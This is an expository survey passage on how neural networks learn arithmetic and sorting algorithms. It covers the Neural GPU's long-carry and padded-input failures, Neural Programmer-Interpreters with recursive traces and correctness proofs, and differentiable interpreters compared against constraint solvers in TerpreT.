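The last row is 1 + 2 + 32 = 35. Wei trained a network with 321 parameters on this rule, using numbers of 2 to 6 bits, and it multiplied every random pair correctly at lengths up to 4,096 bits. All ten training runs succeeded. But Wei supplied the grid of one-bit products and the correct next state for single steps, which nearly gave the network the algorithm. The Neural GPU received the two numbers one after the other in a single column and learned only from the final answer.

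### From 20 bits to 2,000

Kaiser and Sutskever trained the Neural GPU on about 200,000 random examples, 10,000 for each length up to 20 bits. They compared it with an LSTM with attention, which had about 200,000 parameters. On addition, they also compared it with Joulin and Mikolov's stack network. They counted an answer as correct only if every bit was right.

| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
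|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition | 25 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition | 100 | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition | 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication | 2,000 | 100% | not tested | 0% |

The LSTM could not even fit the 20-bit multiplications it was trained on. The Neural GPU made no errors at any length Kaiser and Sutskever could test, though technical limits kept them from testing numbers much longer than 2,000 bits. With only 100 examples per length, some networks learned to add 200-bit numbers, but none learned multiplication.

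Each of these results came from a search over 729 training runs, which covered every combination of three values for six training settings, each with a different seed. Many of the networks could handle 40 or even 200 bits, but usually only a few worked without error at 2,000. The short examples therefore did not determine which procedure a network learned, and finding the good networks required testing them on long problems. Averaging the outputs of five networks helped a great deal, and such groups almost always generalised perfectly on the binary tasks.

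A larger search confirmed that success was rare. Neelakantan, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks*, trained Neural GPUs on 20-digit binary multiplication and tested them on 200-digit numbers. Out of 7,290 runs, 28 got below 1% error. When they added random noise to the gradients, 58 did.

### Getting gradient descent to find a procedure

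For two 20-bit numbers, the network is 82 updates deep, which makes it hard to train. Kaiser and Sutskever used a curriculum that moved to the next length once the network got, for example, 90% of answers right. A fifth of the batches used a random length instead, much like the combined strategy in *Learning to Execute*. They also used dropout, which set between 6% and 13.5% of the numbers in the grid, chosen at random, to zero during training. Without dropout, no multiplication network generalized to 2,000 bits.

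Another technique, parameter-sharing relaxation, temporarily lifts the requirement that every step use the same weights. The network starts with six separate sets of weights and cycles through them, so steps 1 and 7 both use the first set. Training penalises each set's distance from the average of all six, and the penalty grows as the curriculum advances. When training reaches the longest numbers, the trainer replaces the six sets with their average for the rest of training. Kaiser and Sutskever found this technique crucial for multiplication. Almost all 729 networks trained with it fitted the training examples, but few did without it, and none of those generalised.

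Price and colleagues found relaxation less helpful when they trained about 15 seeds per setting on each of 13 tasks. In networks with 128 numbers per cell, starting with a single set of weights reduced the share of runs that fitted the training data from 99% to 77%, but raised the share that generalised from 53% to 62%. These figures pool all the tasks, so relaxation may still help with multiplication. They also found that gradient noise helped little and that using a larger network was the most reliable improvement.

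Kaiser and Sutskever had failed to teach the network long decimal multiplication. Price and colleagues managed it by training the same network on binary multiplication first, then on base 4 and finally on base 10. The intermediate base mattered, as the table of their results for different sizes shows:

| Order of number bases | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | fails | fails | struggles |
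| 2, then 10 | fails | struggles | struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | struggles | works | works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | works | works | works |

Using base 4 instead of base 5 as the intermediate step helped about as much as doubling the numbers per cell from 128 to 256. Another network was trained on 41-symbol binary expressions that mixed all four arithmetic operations, and it got 30% of 201-symbol expressions exactly right.

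### The long-carry test

The 2⁻ᵏ chance that a carry runs on for k places follows from the digits it meets. In random binary numbers, a quarter of the columns hold two 1s and start a carry, a quarter hold two 0s and absorb one, and the remaining half pass it on. In a 100-bit sum, 80 columns have room for a carry to run another 20 places, so the expected number of such carries is

80 × ¼ × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.00002,

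or about one in every 52,000 sums. Even among 2,000-bit sums, only about one in 2,100 would contain one. The numbers in such a test are long, but the carries are short.

In the earlier *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, Wei (2026) measured the difference with a small automaton trained to add by local steps, again with the correct next state as supervision. The automaton settled after 22 steps when adding two random numbers of a million bits each, but took 1,000,001 steps for 11…1 + 1, where the carry crosses the whole number.

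Long carries are also rare in random training data. A set with 10,000 pairs of each length up to 20 bits would contain, on average, about one carry of 15 places or more, so gradient descent has almost no examples to learn from. The networks that Price and colleagues trained typically failed when a carry ran for more than 20 places.

Training on more examples of long carries did not solve the problem. The training numbers had 20 digits, and the networks usually handled carries of length 20 but not 30. A network that had learned a proper carry rule would apply it at the thirtieth digit as well as the twentieth. This result is therefore stronger evidence than the original failures that the networks had not learned a true algorithm, since the original failures could be blamed on the training data.

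In decimal addition, a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten, so carries of k places occur at a rate of about 10⁻ᵏ. Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network with 1,121 different seeds and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. 94% began to fail at between 7 and 9 digits. About 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, about 1% to at least 52, and the best one to 112. Hardly any fell between the two groups. So gradient descent can find something much closer to a carry rule, but even the best network was not exact. Price and colleagues estimated very roughly that it would take 200 million runs to find a network able to carry across 1,000 digits.

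Transformers show a similar split. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers with hundreds of random seeds on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many model sizes the scores formed a low and a high cluster, and larger models had a greater share of successful runs. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports near-perfect 100-digit addition in some runs and large differences between seeds. The score of one network, or of the best among many, is therefore weak evidence of how reliably a training method works.

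### Two times two with zeros in front

Multiplication had similar faults. Price and colleagues tested a network that had an error rate below 1% on random 100-digit decimal numbers. It failed much more often on products equal to a power of the base, or to one less than a power, which involve long carries or highly regular digits. They also gave networks single-digit problems with 99 zeros in front of each digit. A network could compute 2 × 2 correctly and still get 00…02 × 00…02 wrong. One network, picked at random, failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. A random 100-digit number almost never starts with 99 zeros, so no practical random test would include such a problem.

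Networks with different seeds failed on different padded pairs, so averaging several networks removed these errors. Averaging did not help with long carries, because all of the networks failed on them. Because of these results, Papazov and colleagues included numbers made of one repeated digit in their 2026 tests. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that on such structured inputs the Neural GPU generalises to at most 20 digits for binary addition and 8 for binary multiplication, compared with 2,000 on random ones.

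### The 2017 redesign

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, tried to make training faster and more reliable. They replaced tanh and σ with piecewise-linear versions, which reach their limits exactly. A unit stuck at its limit has zero gradient and stops learning, so they added a small penalty for getting too close. They also let some of the values in each cell come from the left or right neighbour instead of the cell itself, which makes it easier to move digits along the grid. With these changes, training no longer needed parameter-sharing relaxation.

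The new network needed about 800 training steps to learn binary multiplication, compared with 30,000 for the original. Each step took longer because it covered all training lengths at once, but the network still reached 99% accuracy on 200-bit numbers in under 15 minutes. The straight-line functions contributed most to generalisation. Networks without them fitted the training set easily but did poorly on longer numbers. The new network could also learn decimal multiplication without going through other bases if each decimal digit was written as four bits.

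Freivalds and Liepins state in their summary that all the trained models generalise to inputs 100 times longer with less than 1% error. Their detailed results are weaker. All five networks got more than 90% of the bits right at that length, but only two got more than 99%. Even 99% accuracy would leave about 40 wrong bits in a 4,000-bit product. The best network made at least one error in 19 of 1,024 answers. Most of the networks also made a few errors on short problems, sometimes including ones from the training set.

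The redesign made good networks much more common, but the objection about structured inputs remains unanswered. Freivalds and Liepins report no tests with long carries or padded zeros, and they say that their networks have not yet truly inferred an algorithm.

### Rounding the state, and testing every input

The carry failures may come from drift, the build-up of small errors in the cells' numbers as a carry travels. In *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, Robinson (2020) tested a remedy on a Neural GPU trained on binary sums of up to 20 places, rounding the network's numbers to the nearest of a few fixed values after each step. At length 900, this raised accuracy from 97% to 100% on random sums and from 98.5% to 100% on sums with long carries. The task was easier than the one Price and colleagues used, because Robinson presented corresponding digits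 of the two numbers together. On a different task, checking whether brackets match, rounding raised accuracy only to 99%, so drift was not the only problem.

Long carries are not the hardest cases for every system. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested three versions of a language model that wrote out its working. They got at least 96.8% of sums right when the carry ran through every digit, but only 66% to 74% when the digits looked likely to produce a long carry but didn't. Because different systems have different faults, a structured test can miss those its designer didn't anticipate.

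Researchers can test every input when the numbers are short. Zhechev and Walas (2026), in *NCPU*, trained cellular automata to add 8-bit numbers from inputs and answers, and all ten runs scored 100% on random tests. They then retrained two networks with the same code and checked all 65,536 possible sums. One network got 7 wrong and the other 6. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random sums would find no error about nine times out of ten.

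## The Neural Programmer-Interpreter: learning from full execution traces

The Neural GPU learned long multiplication from finished answers alone. In the month it appeared, Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, instead trained a network on full execution traces, which showed every step and marked every subprogram call and return. Their network, the NPI, learned addition from 640 examples and added numbers of 3,000 digits. A later change to the traces made it possible to prove that such a network is correct on every input.

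### One core for many programs

The NPI stores each program as an embedding p, a learned list of numbers, in a table with one row per program. Each row also holds the program's key, a shorter list. A single LSTM, the core, runs every program with the same weights, and the embedding determines which program it runs. Each task has its own encoder, which turns the current observation into a fixed-length list of numbers, so that one core can work with digits, arrays or images.

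At each step the system computes

s = f_enc(e, a) and h ← f_lstm(s, p, h),

r = f_end(h), k = f_prog(h) and a′ = f_arg(h).

Here e is the observation, a holds the arguments of the running program, and h is the core's hidden state. The output r is the probability that the program should now return to its caller. The output k is a key for the next program, and a′ holds that program's arguments. The system compares k with every stored key and calls the program whose key matches best.

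A call stack keeps track of unfinished programs. On each call, the system saves the caller's hidden state and embedding, and starts the new program with h set to zero. When r passes 0.5, the program ends and the system restores what it saved. One program, ACT, calls no other programs and only carries out an elementary action, such as moving a pointer or writing a digit.

Picking one program from a table is a discrete choice, but the NPI needs no differentiable relaxation, because the trace gives the correct choice at every step. Training maximises the sum of

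log P(next program) + log P(next arguments) + log P(return or continue)

over all steps, and always continues from the correct program, whichever one the network preferred. The subprograms can also train separately. That matters for sorting, where a full trace grows with the square of the array's length and soon becomes too long to train on in one piece. Reed and de Freitas drew more examples from the programs with the largest current errors, which worked much better than their best hand-designed curriculum.

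### Adding 96 and 125

For addition, the environment is a scratch pad with four rows: the two numbers, the carries and the output. Each row has a pointer, which starts in the rightmost column, and the network sees only the four digits under the pointers. In the first column, which holds 6 and 5, the trained network produced these steps:

```
ADD
  ADD1
    write 1 in the output row
    CARRY
      move the carry pointer left
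      write 1 in the carry row
      move the carry pointer right
  LSHIFT
    move all four pointers left (four actions)
```

ADD then called ADD1 again. The second column held 9, 2 and the carried 1, which add up to 12, so ADD1 wrote 2 and called CARRY. In the third column, the 1 of 125 and the carried 1 made 2. ADD1 wrote it without calling CARRY, and the output row read 221. The sum took 21 elementary actions and eight subprogram calls. A training trace labels each of these, whereas input-output supervision would have supplied only the answer, 221.

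The Neural Programmer-Interpreter writes the carry as a digit on the scratch pad, so the network does not have to hold it in its hidden state. The drift that may corrupt long carries in a Neural GPU therefore cannot affect this stored digit.

### Long sums, and sorting that loses count

Reed and de Freitas trained the NPI on 32 addition problems of each length from 1 to 20 digits, and it was right at every length they tried, up to 3,000 digits. They also trained an ordinary LSTM on twice as many examples, without traces. It received the digits of the two numbers in reverse order, one column at a time, and output each digit of the answer immediately. This LSTM generalised to just over 2,000 digits. When it received the same aligned digits but had to read them all before answering, it barely got past five digits. Much of the length generalisation in addition therefore seems to come from seeing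 one column at a time, and not only from the traces.

Sorting is a harder test. Bubble sort sweeps through an array from left to right, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats the sweep until the array is sorted. The NPI learned it from 1,216 traces, 64 for each array length from 2 to 20, and could sort arrays of up to about 60 single-digit numbers. An LSTM trained on the same number of examples failed on arrays longer than 25. On arrays of 60 or more, the NPI's pointers moved the wrong number of steps in a sweep, which Reed and de Freitas took to be a problem with counting.

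On arrays of 20 numbers, the NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 examples, while the LSTM needed more than 250. This is partly because each of the NPI's examples contained much more information. The trace of one such sort includes 20 sweeps of 19 comparisons, so eight traces contain 3,040 labelled comparisons.

A single NPI also learned all three tasks in the paper and their 21 subprograms. The third task was to turn a camera around a 3D model of a car until it reached a given view. The shared network got 97% of ten-digit sums right, compared with 100% for a network trained on addition alone. It sorted every five-item array and succeeded on 89.9% of trials with unfamiliar cars, slightly more than a network trained only on the camera task.

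Reed and de Freitas then froze this network and added a program, MAX, to find the largest number in an array. MAX calls BUBBLESORT and then another new program, RJMP, which moves the pointers to the right-hand end. Training changed only the two new programs' embeddings. MAX always gave the right answer, and the scores on the old tasks stayed the same. But MAX only chains two calls, so this is weak evidence that a frozen core could run a new program with complicated branching. *Improving the Universality and Learnability of Neural Programmer-Interpreters with Combinator Abstraction* (Xiao, Liao and Yuan, 2018) proposed building programs from four fixed patterns, so that the core has fewer and simpler things to interpret.

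### Programs that call themselves

In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) attributed the sorting failures to the hidden state. In the original traces, a sweep is a loop inside one program. The hidden state carries over from each comparison to the next, so by the sixtieth comparison it has been updated more times than it ever was in training. Cai and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to rely on irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length.

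To fix this, they changed the traces but not the network design. In the new addition traces, ADD handles one column, moves the pointers left and then calls itself. Each call starts with the hidden state at zero, so if the digits under the pointers are the same, the network does the same thing in column 5,000 as in column 1.

Bubble sort needs three such self-calls: one for the whole procedure, one for the comparisons within a sweep, and one for moving the pointers back. Cai and colleagues trained three versions on the same 100 problems, with arrays of at most two items, and tested each on 30 random arrays per length.

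| Version | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items | 8 items | 20 items | 90 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recursion | 100% | 6.7% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One self-call | 100% | 23% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All three self-calls | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding one self-call barely helped. It replaces only the outermost loop, so the comparisons within a sweep and the moves back to the start still run as loops. In another experiment, where the longest training arrays had seven items, the non-recursive network sorted 86.7% of seven-item arrays but only 6.7% of eight-item ones, as one would expect if its behaviour depended on the training length.

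Training on quicksort, which splits an array around one of its items and then sorts each part, used only four traces of five-item arrays. The recursive network correctly sorted every test array, up to 70 items. Without recursion, accuracy fell to 73.3% at 11 items, 30% at 20 and zero at 70. Both versions correctly added numbers of up to 5,000 digits after training on 200 traces of at most three digits, so random addition tests showed no difference between them.

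### A proof from finitely many cases

Recursion also allowed Cai and colleagues to prove that their networks are correct. Let P be the correct program and M the trained network. Let V be the set of all sequences of inputs that a single call can receive, step by step, while P solves any valid problem. They have to check that

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V,

which means that the network always takes the same next step as the correct program. If this holds, the rest follows by induction. The first step is right, so the scratch pad changes just as it would under P. The next input therefore also belongs to V, the next step is right too, and so on to the end of the problem, however long it is.

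The check is possible because V is finite. The hidden state is zero at the start of each call, so earlier steps can affect the network only through the scratch pad. Each call takes a limited number of steps, and each observation has a limited number of values. In recursive addition, one call to ADD involves only two neighbouring columns, so V only has to cover every possible transition between two columns. Without recursion, a single call gets longer as the number gets longer, so V is infinite.

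Cai and colleagues covered V with 20,181 problems for addition and 73 graphs for topological sort, which orders a graph's points so that every one-way link points forwards. Quicksort and bubble sort needed only one ten-item array each. The networks reproduced the correct trace on all of them. The addition network had trained on only 200 traces, so it must have generalised to many combinations of digits it had never seen. The proof also covers the long carries on which Neural GPUs failed, because a carry across a thousand columns only repeats cases already checked.

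The proof depends on several conditions:

- Someone must already have the correct program P, because it defines both V and the right answers. Cai and colleagues worked out V partly by hand, and a missing case would leave a gap in the proof.
- The observations must be few and discrete. For handwritten digits or speech, the set of cases could be infinite.
- The addition proof assumes two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues say that a larger set of problems could remove both restrictions.
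- The bubble sort they verified is not the one in the table. Showing the network the numbers themselves made V too large, so in the verified version the environment compares the two numbers and reports the result.

They also simplified quicksort because an earlier version had too many functions and observations for them to work out all the cases, even though it sorted just as well in tests.

### Does the trace already contain the algorithm?

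A program that generates bubble sort traces is itself a working bubble sort, so anyone who has one can already sort arrays of any length and has no practical use for a network that can sort 60 items. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner et al., 2019) attributes the limited practical interest in the NPI to its need for traces.

The traces supply a large part of the algorithm: the list of subprograms, which of them call which, and when they return. The network still has to infer the conditions for each choice from examples. For addition, it must learn that ADD1 calls CARRY when a column adds up to ten or more, and which digit to write for each of the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. Quicksort leaves less to learn because the environment makes the comparisons and gives the network four yes-or-no answers, so there are at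 most 16 different observations. This makes it much less surprising that the network can learn quicksort from four traces.

A network can have the whole algorithm in its training data and still fail to learn it. The clearest evidence comes from topological sort, where the recursive and non-recursive traces contain the same elementary actions and differ only in their call structure, which people designed. After training on one trace of a five-point graph, the recursive network solved every test graph, up to 70 points, while the non-recursive one solved 6.7% of five-point graphs and none with eight or more. The non-recursive results suggest that checking every call against a reference program prevents only some of the shortcuts that networks can find when they train on answers alone, although Kant argues that it prevents such shortcuts.

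Traces are more valuable when the trace generator has information that the network will not have. In the camera task, the generator had the angle of each car, but the network received only pixels. The network learned to decide from the image which way to turn, which the generator could not do. Reed and de Freitas acknowledge that combining an image classifier with a conventional route calculation would also be sensible. Later graph networks use traces in the form of step-by-step hints.

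### Training with fewer annotations

Recording someone's actions is often easy, for example by logging mouse clicks, but annotating the calls behind them takes extra work. In *Neural Program Lattices*, Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) therefore trained an NPI-like network mostly on plain sequences of actions. This is difficult because the number of call structures that could have produced a sequence grows exponentially with its length. Their method groups the possibilities by the depth of the call stack and the number of actions taken so far, and keeps one weighted average of the stacks in each group, much like the mixture in Joulin and Mikolov's stack network.

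The training set had 16 addition traces for each length from 1 to 10 digits, and only one of each 16 had its calls annotated. The network did about as well as an NPI trained with all 160 traces annotated. An NPI trained on only the ten annotated traces could not add numbers of more than ten digits, so the unannotated traces clearly helped. Both kinds of network were somewhat sensitive to the random seed, and in these experiments even the fully annotated NPI fell short of 100% accuracy at 500 digits.

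Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, reduced the annotated traces from ten to three. They replaced the LSTM's hidden state with a counter of the steps each procedure has taken. This leaves so few internal states that the training method can compute exact gradients instead of approximating them. Their network got every 1,000-digit test sum right. However, with fewer than ten annotated traces they had to stop training early, and they tested several snapshots of the network to get this result. Plain sequences helped only when the annotated traces already gave decent results, because the plain sequences could also pull the network towards a different call structure. The method does not allow recursion, which the proof by Cai and colleagues requires.

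A year later, the same group removed the annotations entirely. In *Hierarchical Variational Imitation Learning of Control Programs*, Fox, Shin and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to infer the calls behind each sequence of actions. It reads the whole sequence, including later steps, and its inferences guide the training of the main network. After 30 demonstrations of bubble sort on lists of up to ten numbers, the main network reproduced 76% of test traces exactly. The rest contained errors, even though the test lists were no longer than those in training. An LSTM needed more than 70 demonstrations to reach the same accuracy.

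### Tests of success instead of traces

Pierrot and colleagues used no demonstrations. Their system, AlphaNPI, receives a list of programs to learn, a level for each program, and a test of whether each program has succeeded. For bubble sort, the test is whether the list is in order. A program may call only itself or programs on lower levels, and training starts at the lowest level. The system tries out sequences of calls with a tree search, similar to the one AlphaZero uses to play Go, and trains the network to imitate the sequences the search selects. Earlier, Xiao and colleagues had serious difficulty training NPI-style networks with a simpler form of reinforcement learning.

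After training on lists of two to four numbers, the recursive AlphaNPI sorted all 40 test lists of 100 numbers using the search, which can try out calls and use the success tests before committing to one. When the network chose each call without the search, it sorted 70% of ten-item lists and 10% of 100-item lists. The network did not need the search for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of discs between three pegs. After training on two discs, it solved the puzzle with twelve, which takes at least 4,095 moves.

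AlphaNPI still depends on people to divide the task into programs. When it was trained with only elementary actions on lists of up to four numbers, it sorted only 42% of four-item lists and 1% of six-item lists, even with the search. The list of programs and their tests now provides much of the information that the NPI took from traces.

Another option is to build the call structure into the machine that the network operates. *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples* (2017) describes a neural parser that trains without traces but operates a machine with a stack and call and return instructions. The network bases each decision only on the top of the stack, much as a recursive NPI looks only at the current call, and it scored 100% on all the test sets. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) reports that a network learning only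 from inputs and outputs can struggle on harder tasks, and that supplying the correct programs during training helps. Papazov and colleagues, by contrast, train on actions without any call structure.

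## Differentiable interpreters: searching for source code by gradient descent

A Neural Programmer-Interpreter needs a record of every step, and the program it learns stays hidden in its weights. In 2015 and 2016, several groups tried to avoid one or both of these drawbacks. The most direct approach fixes an interpreter, the software that runs source code line by line, and treats the code as the unknown. Gradient descent must find the code from only inputs and correct outputs. If it succeeds, the result is an ordinary program that people can read and check.

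### From choices to probabilities

A differentiable interpreter applies a differentiable relaxation to source code. It gives every option a probability, runs all the options and mixes the results. Suppose a one-line program applies either ADD or SUB to 3 and 1, and the correct output is 4. Let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) be the probability of ADD, where m is an adjustable number. ADD gives 4 and SUB gives 2, so the output is 4 with probability p and 2 with probability 1 − p. The interpreter keeps both possibilities instead of averaging them into a 3, which neither instruction produces. The loss and its slope are

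L = −log p and dL/dm = −(1 − p).

At the start, m is 0 and p is 0.5, so the slope is −0.5. With a step size of 1, gradient descent raises m to 0.5 and p to 0.62. After ten steps, p is 0.91. When training ends, the trainer keeps the most probable option, so the program is ADD.

If a program has ten lines and each line can be any of eight instructions, there are about a billion possible programs. The interpreter represents these choices with only 80 probabilities, and the gradient from one run that mixes the instructions by probability gives the direction in which to adjust all of them.

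The price is that the interpreter treats its uncertain values as independent. Take two unknown bits whose parity is known to be 1, which means that exactly one of them is 1. If a and b are the probabilities that each bit is 1, then

P(parity = 1) = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b.

The slope is 1 − 2b with respect to a and 1 − 2a with respect to b. Both slopes are zero at the uniform start, a = b = 0.5, so gradient descent does not move, even though (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect answers. Separate probabilities for each bit cannot express that the answer is one of these two pairs.

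In this case a small push is enough. If a starts at 0.6, the slope for b is −0.2, so b falls, which raises a. Random starting values or noise in the gradients can supply the push, but larger problems have points where the search gets stuck that are much harder to leave.

### The neural random-access machine

Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Random-Access Machines*, used such mixtures in a machine that works with pointers, numbers that give the memory address of other data. Their neural random-access machine, or NRAM, has no source code. At each step a neural controller wires together 14 fixed modules, such as READ, WRITE, ADD and LESS-THAN, choosing where each module gets its inputs and which results go into the registers. Registers and memory cells hold probability distributions over the integers from 0 to M − 1. For a module m with uncertain inputs A and B,

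P(m(A, B) = c) = Σ P(A = a) P(B = b), summed over all a and b with m(a, b) = c.

The controller receives only one number from each register, the probability that the register holds 0. The number of parameters therefore does not depend on M, so the memory can grow after training. This restriction also forces the controller to use the modules for arithmetic.

The NRAM learned five easy tasks, including copying and reversing an array, from inputs and answers alone. It trained on arrays of at most 15 or 20 items and made no errors on arrays of up to 50, the longest that fitted in the available memory. Kurach and colleagues could see how it copied an array. After one set-up step, the controller built the same circuit at every step, which read an item, added a fixed offset to its address and wrote the item to the resulting address. They checked by hand that a version with definite choices in place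 of the mixtures copies arrays of any length.

One of five harder tasks was following a linked list, whose items lie scattered in memory, each with a pointer to the next. On three of these tasks, error rates stayed low on inputs at least twice as long as those in training. But on four of the five, replacing the mixtures with definite choices raised the error to 70% or more, so those networks had not learned a discrete program that could be extracted. Even with the best settings, only about 11% of random seeds reached zero error, and without gradient noise about 1% did. Neelakantan and colleagues also found that noise made more than ten times as many random starts succeed.

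### Program sketches with gaps

Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2016), in *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter*, let a person write most of the program. Forth is a programming language whose commands act mainly on a stack. The programmer writes a sketch, a Forth program with gaps, and a small neural network fills each gap. Because the current line can be uncertain too, the interpreter keeps a probability cᵢ for each command i and computes the next state of the machine as

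Sₙ₊₁ = Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢ(Sₙ),

where wᵢ(S) is the state that command i would produce from S.

The sorting sketches contain the loops of bubble sort. In the Compare sketch, the network looks at two numbers and only decides whether to swap them. In the Permute sketch, it must also learn how to rearrange the three values involved. The table gives the share of items in the right place, with an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network for comparison.

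| System | Items in test | Trained on 2 items | Trained on 3 | Trained on 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare sketch | 8 | 100% | 100% | 49.2% |
| Compare sketch | 64 | 100% | 100% | 20.7% |
| Permute sketch | 8 | 100% | 100% | 19.8% |
| Permute sketch | 64 | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary network | 8 | 26.2% | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| Ordinary network | 64 | 13.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |

Both sketches did worse after training on longer lists. Sorting four items takes the machine through 120 states, and training became unstable when gradients had to pass back through all of them.

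Addition needs fewer steps and was easier to learn. The sketch moves from column to column, and the networks in the gaps work out the digit and the carry. After training on pairs of one-digit numbers, the more detailed of two sketches added pairs of 32-digit numbers without error. The less detailed one got 99.5% of digits right, and 100% after training on two-digit numbers. An ordinary network trained on four-digit numbers scored 99.8% at that length and 13.3% at 32 digits.

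Most of this length generalisation comes from the programmer. The network in the Compare sketch only has to handle the 100 possible pairs of digits, and those for addition only the 200 combinations of two digits and a carry. The hand-written loop extends the computation to inputs of any length. Like an NPI trace, a sketch supplies much of the algorithm, but the programmer does not have to know what belongs in the gaps.

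### TerpreT: one description, four solvers

Computer scientists had been searching for programs by other means for decades, so the fair test of gradient descent is against those methods. Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, designed a language for making that comparison. A TerpreT description lists the unknown parts of a program and defines how the interpreter runs it. Software then translates the same description for four solvers:

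- Gradient descent adjusts probabilities, as in the ADD and SUB example.
- Integer linear programming (ILP) expresses the choices as variables that must equal 0 or 1, subject to linear constraints.
- An SMT solver looks for values that make one large logical formula true.
- SKETCH, an existing program synthesis system, fills the holes in a partial program so that it meets a specification.

The last two are constraint solvers, which solve the ADD and SUB example by deduction. SUB gives 2, but the output must be 4, so the instruction is ADD. In a longer program, one such contradiction can eliminate a huge number of candidates at once.

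Gaunt and colleagues set three tasks on each of four kinds of machine: a Turing machine, Boolean circuits and two low-level languages with jumps, called Basic Block and Assembly. Each task came with 5 to 16 examples. Gradient descent had 20 random starts without tuning and then, for most tasks, 2,400 more runs covering 120 combinations of settings. The other solvers had one run of up to four hours per task. A dash means the solver found no solution.

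| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, untuned | Gradient descent, best settings | ILP | SMT | SKETCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: invert bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
| Turing: prepend a zero | 10⁹ | 60% | 100% | 17 s | 0.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Turing: binary decrement | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 192 s | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit: controlled swap | 10¹⁰ | – | – | 2.5 s | 0.7 s | 2.7 s |
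| Circuit: full adder | 10¹³ | – | – | 38 s | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Circuit: two-bit adder | 10²² | – | – | 13,077 s | 174 s | 355 s |
| Basic Block: array access | 10¹⁴ | 15% | 50% | 98 s | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| Basic Block: decrement array | 10¹⁹ | – | 5% | – | – | 559 s |
| Basic Block: linked list | 10³³ | – | – | – | – | 5,493 s |
| Assembly: array access | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 s | 11 s | 3.8 s |
| Assembly: decrement array | 10²⁰ | – | – | – | – | 69 s |
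| Assembly: linked list | 10²⁹ | – | – | – | – | 17 s |

SKETCH solved all twelve tasks, ILP and SMT eight each, and gradient descent six.

In binary decrement, the Turing machine must subtract 1 from a binary number, for example turning 110 into 101. Without tuning, one run in 20 succeeded. The best settings raised the success rate to 25%, but the average over all 2,400 tuned runs was 2%. An untuned run took 163 seconds, so at a 5% success rate, finding a solution would take about 54 minutes on average. The SMT solver took 1.6 seconds.

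The results for circuits were more surprising, because circuits have no loops or jumps. A full adder, which adds two bits and a carry, needs only five logic gates, but none of the 2,400 runs found one. When Gaunt and colleagues repeated the search with runs five times as long, three succeeded.

Still, the winning solver has only been shown to find short programs. Gaunt and colleagues added a thirteenth task, merging two sorted lists, with about 10¹⁰³ possible programs, and no solver finished it in 40 hours.

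### Stuck between 0 and 1

Gaunt and colleagues studied a puzzle called the parity chain to find out why gradient descent stalls. K bits are arranged in a ring. The first bit is 0, and each pair of neighbours must have parity 0, so neighbours are equal and every bit must be 0. A person can solve the puzzle by going round the ring once.

Gradient descent can instead settle on a pattern such as

0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0,

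where each number is the probability that the bit is 1. A bit on the edge of this island, with probability b of being 1, has a 0 on one side and a 1 on the other. The log-probability of its two observed parities is log(1 − b) + log b, which is highest at b = ½. The neighbours pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the bit stays where it is. The 1s inside the island agree with each other, and correcting the mistake would mean changing all of them together.

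Such a pattern is a local optimum: no small change improves it, although a better solution exists elsewhere. Gaunt and colleagues proved that the slope is zero at every island pattern and that there are at least 2^((K−1)/2) of them, or about three billion for 64 bits. They also measured how often gradient descent found the correct answer:

| Bits in the ring | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
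| Untuned | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Average over all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

They consider the 80% at 64 bits an anomaly, because with those settings the random start had hardly any effect and the successful runs were nearly identical. At 128 bits, no settings worked.

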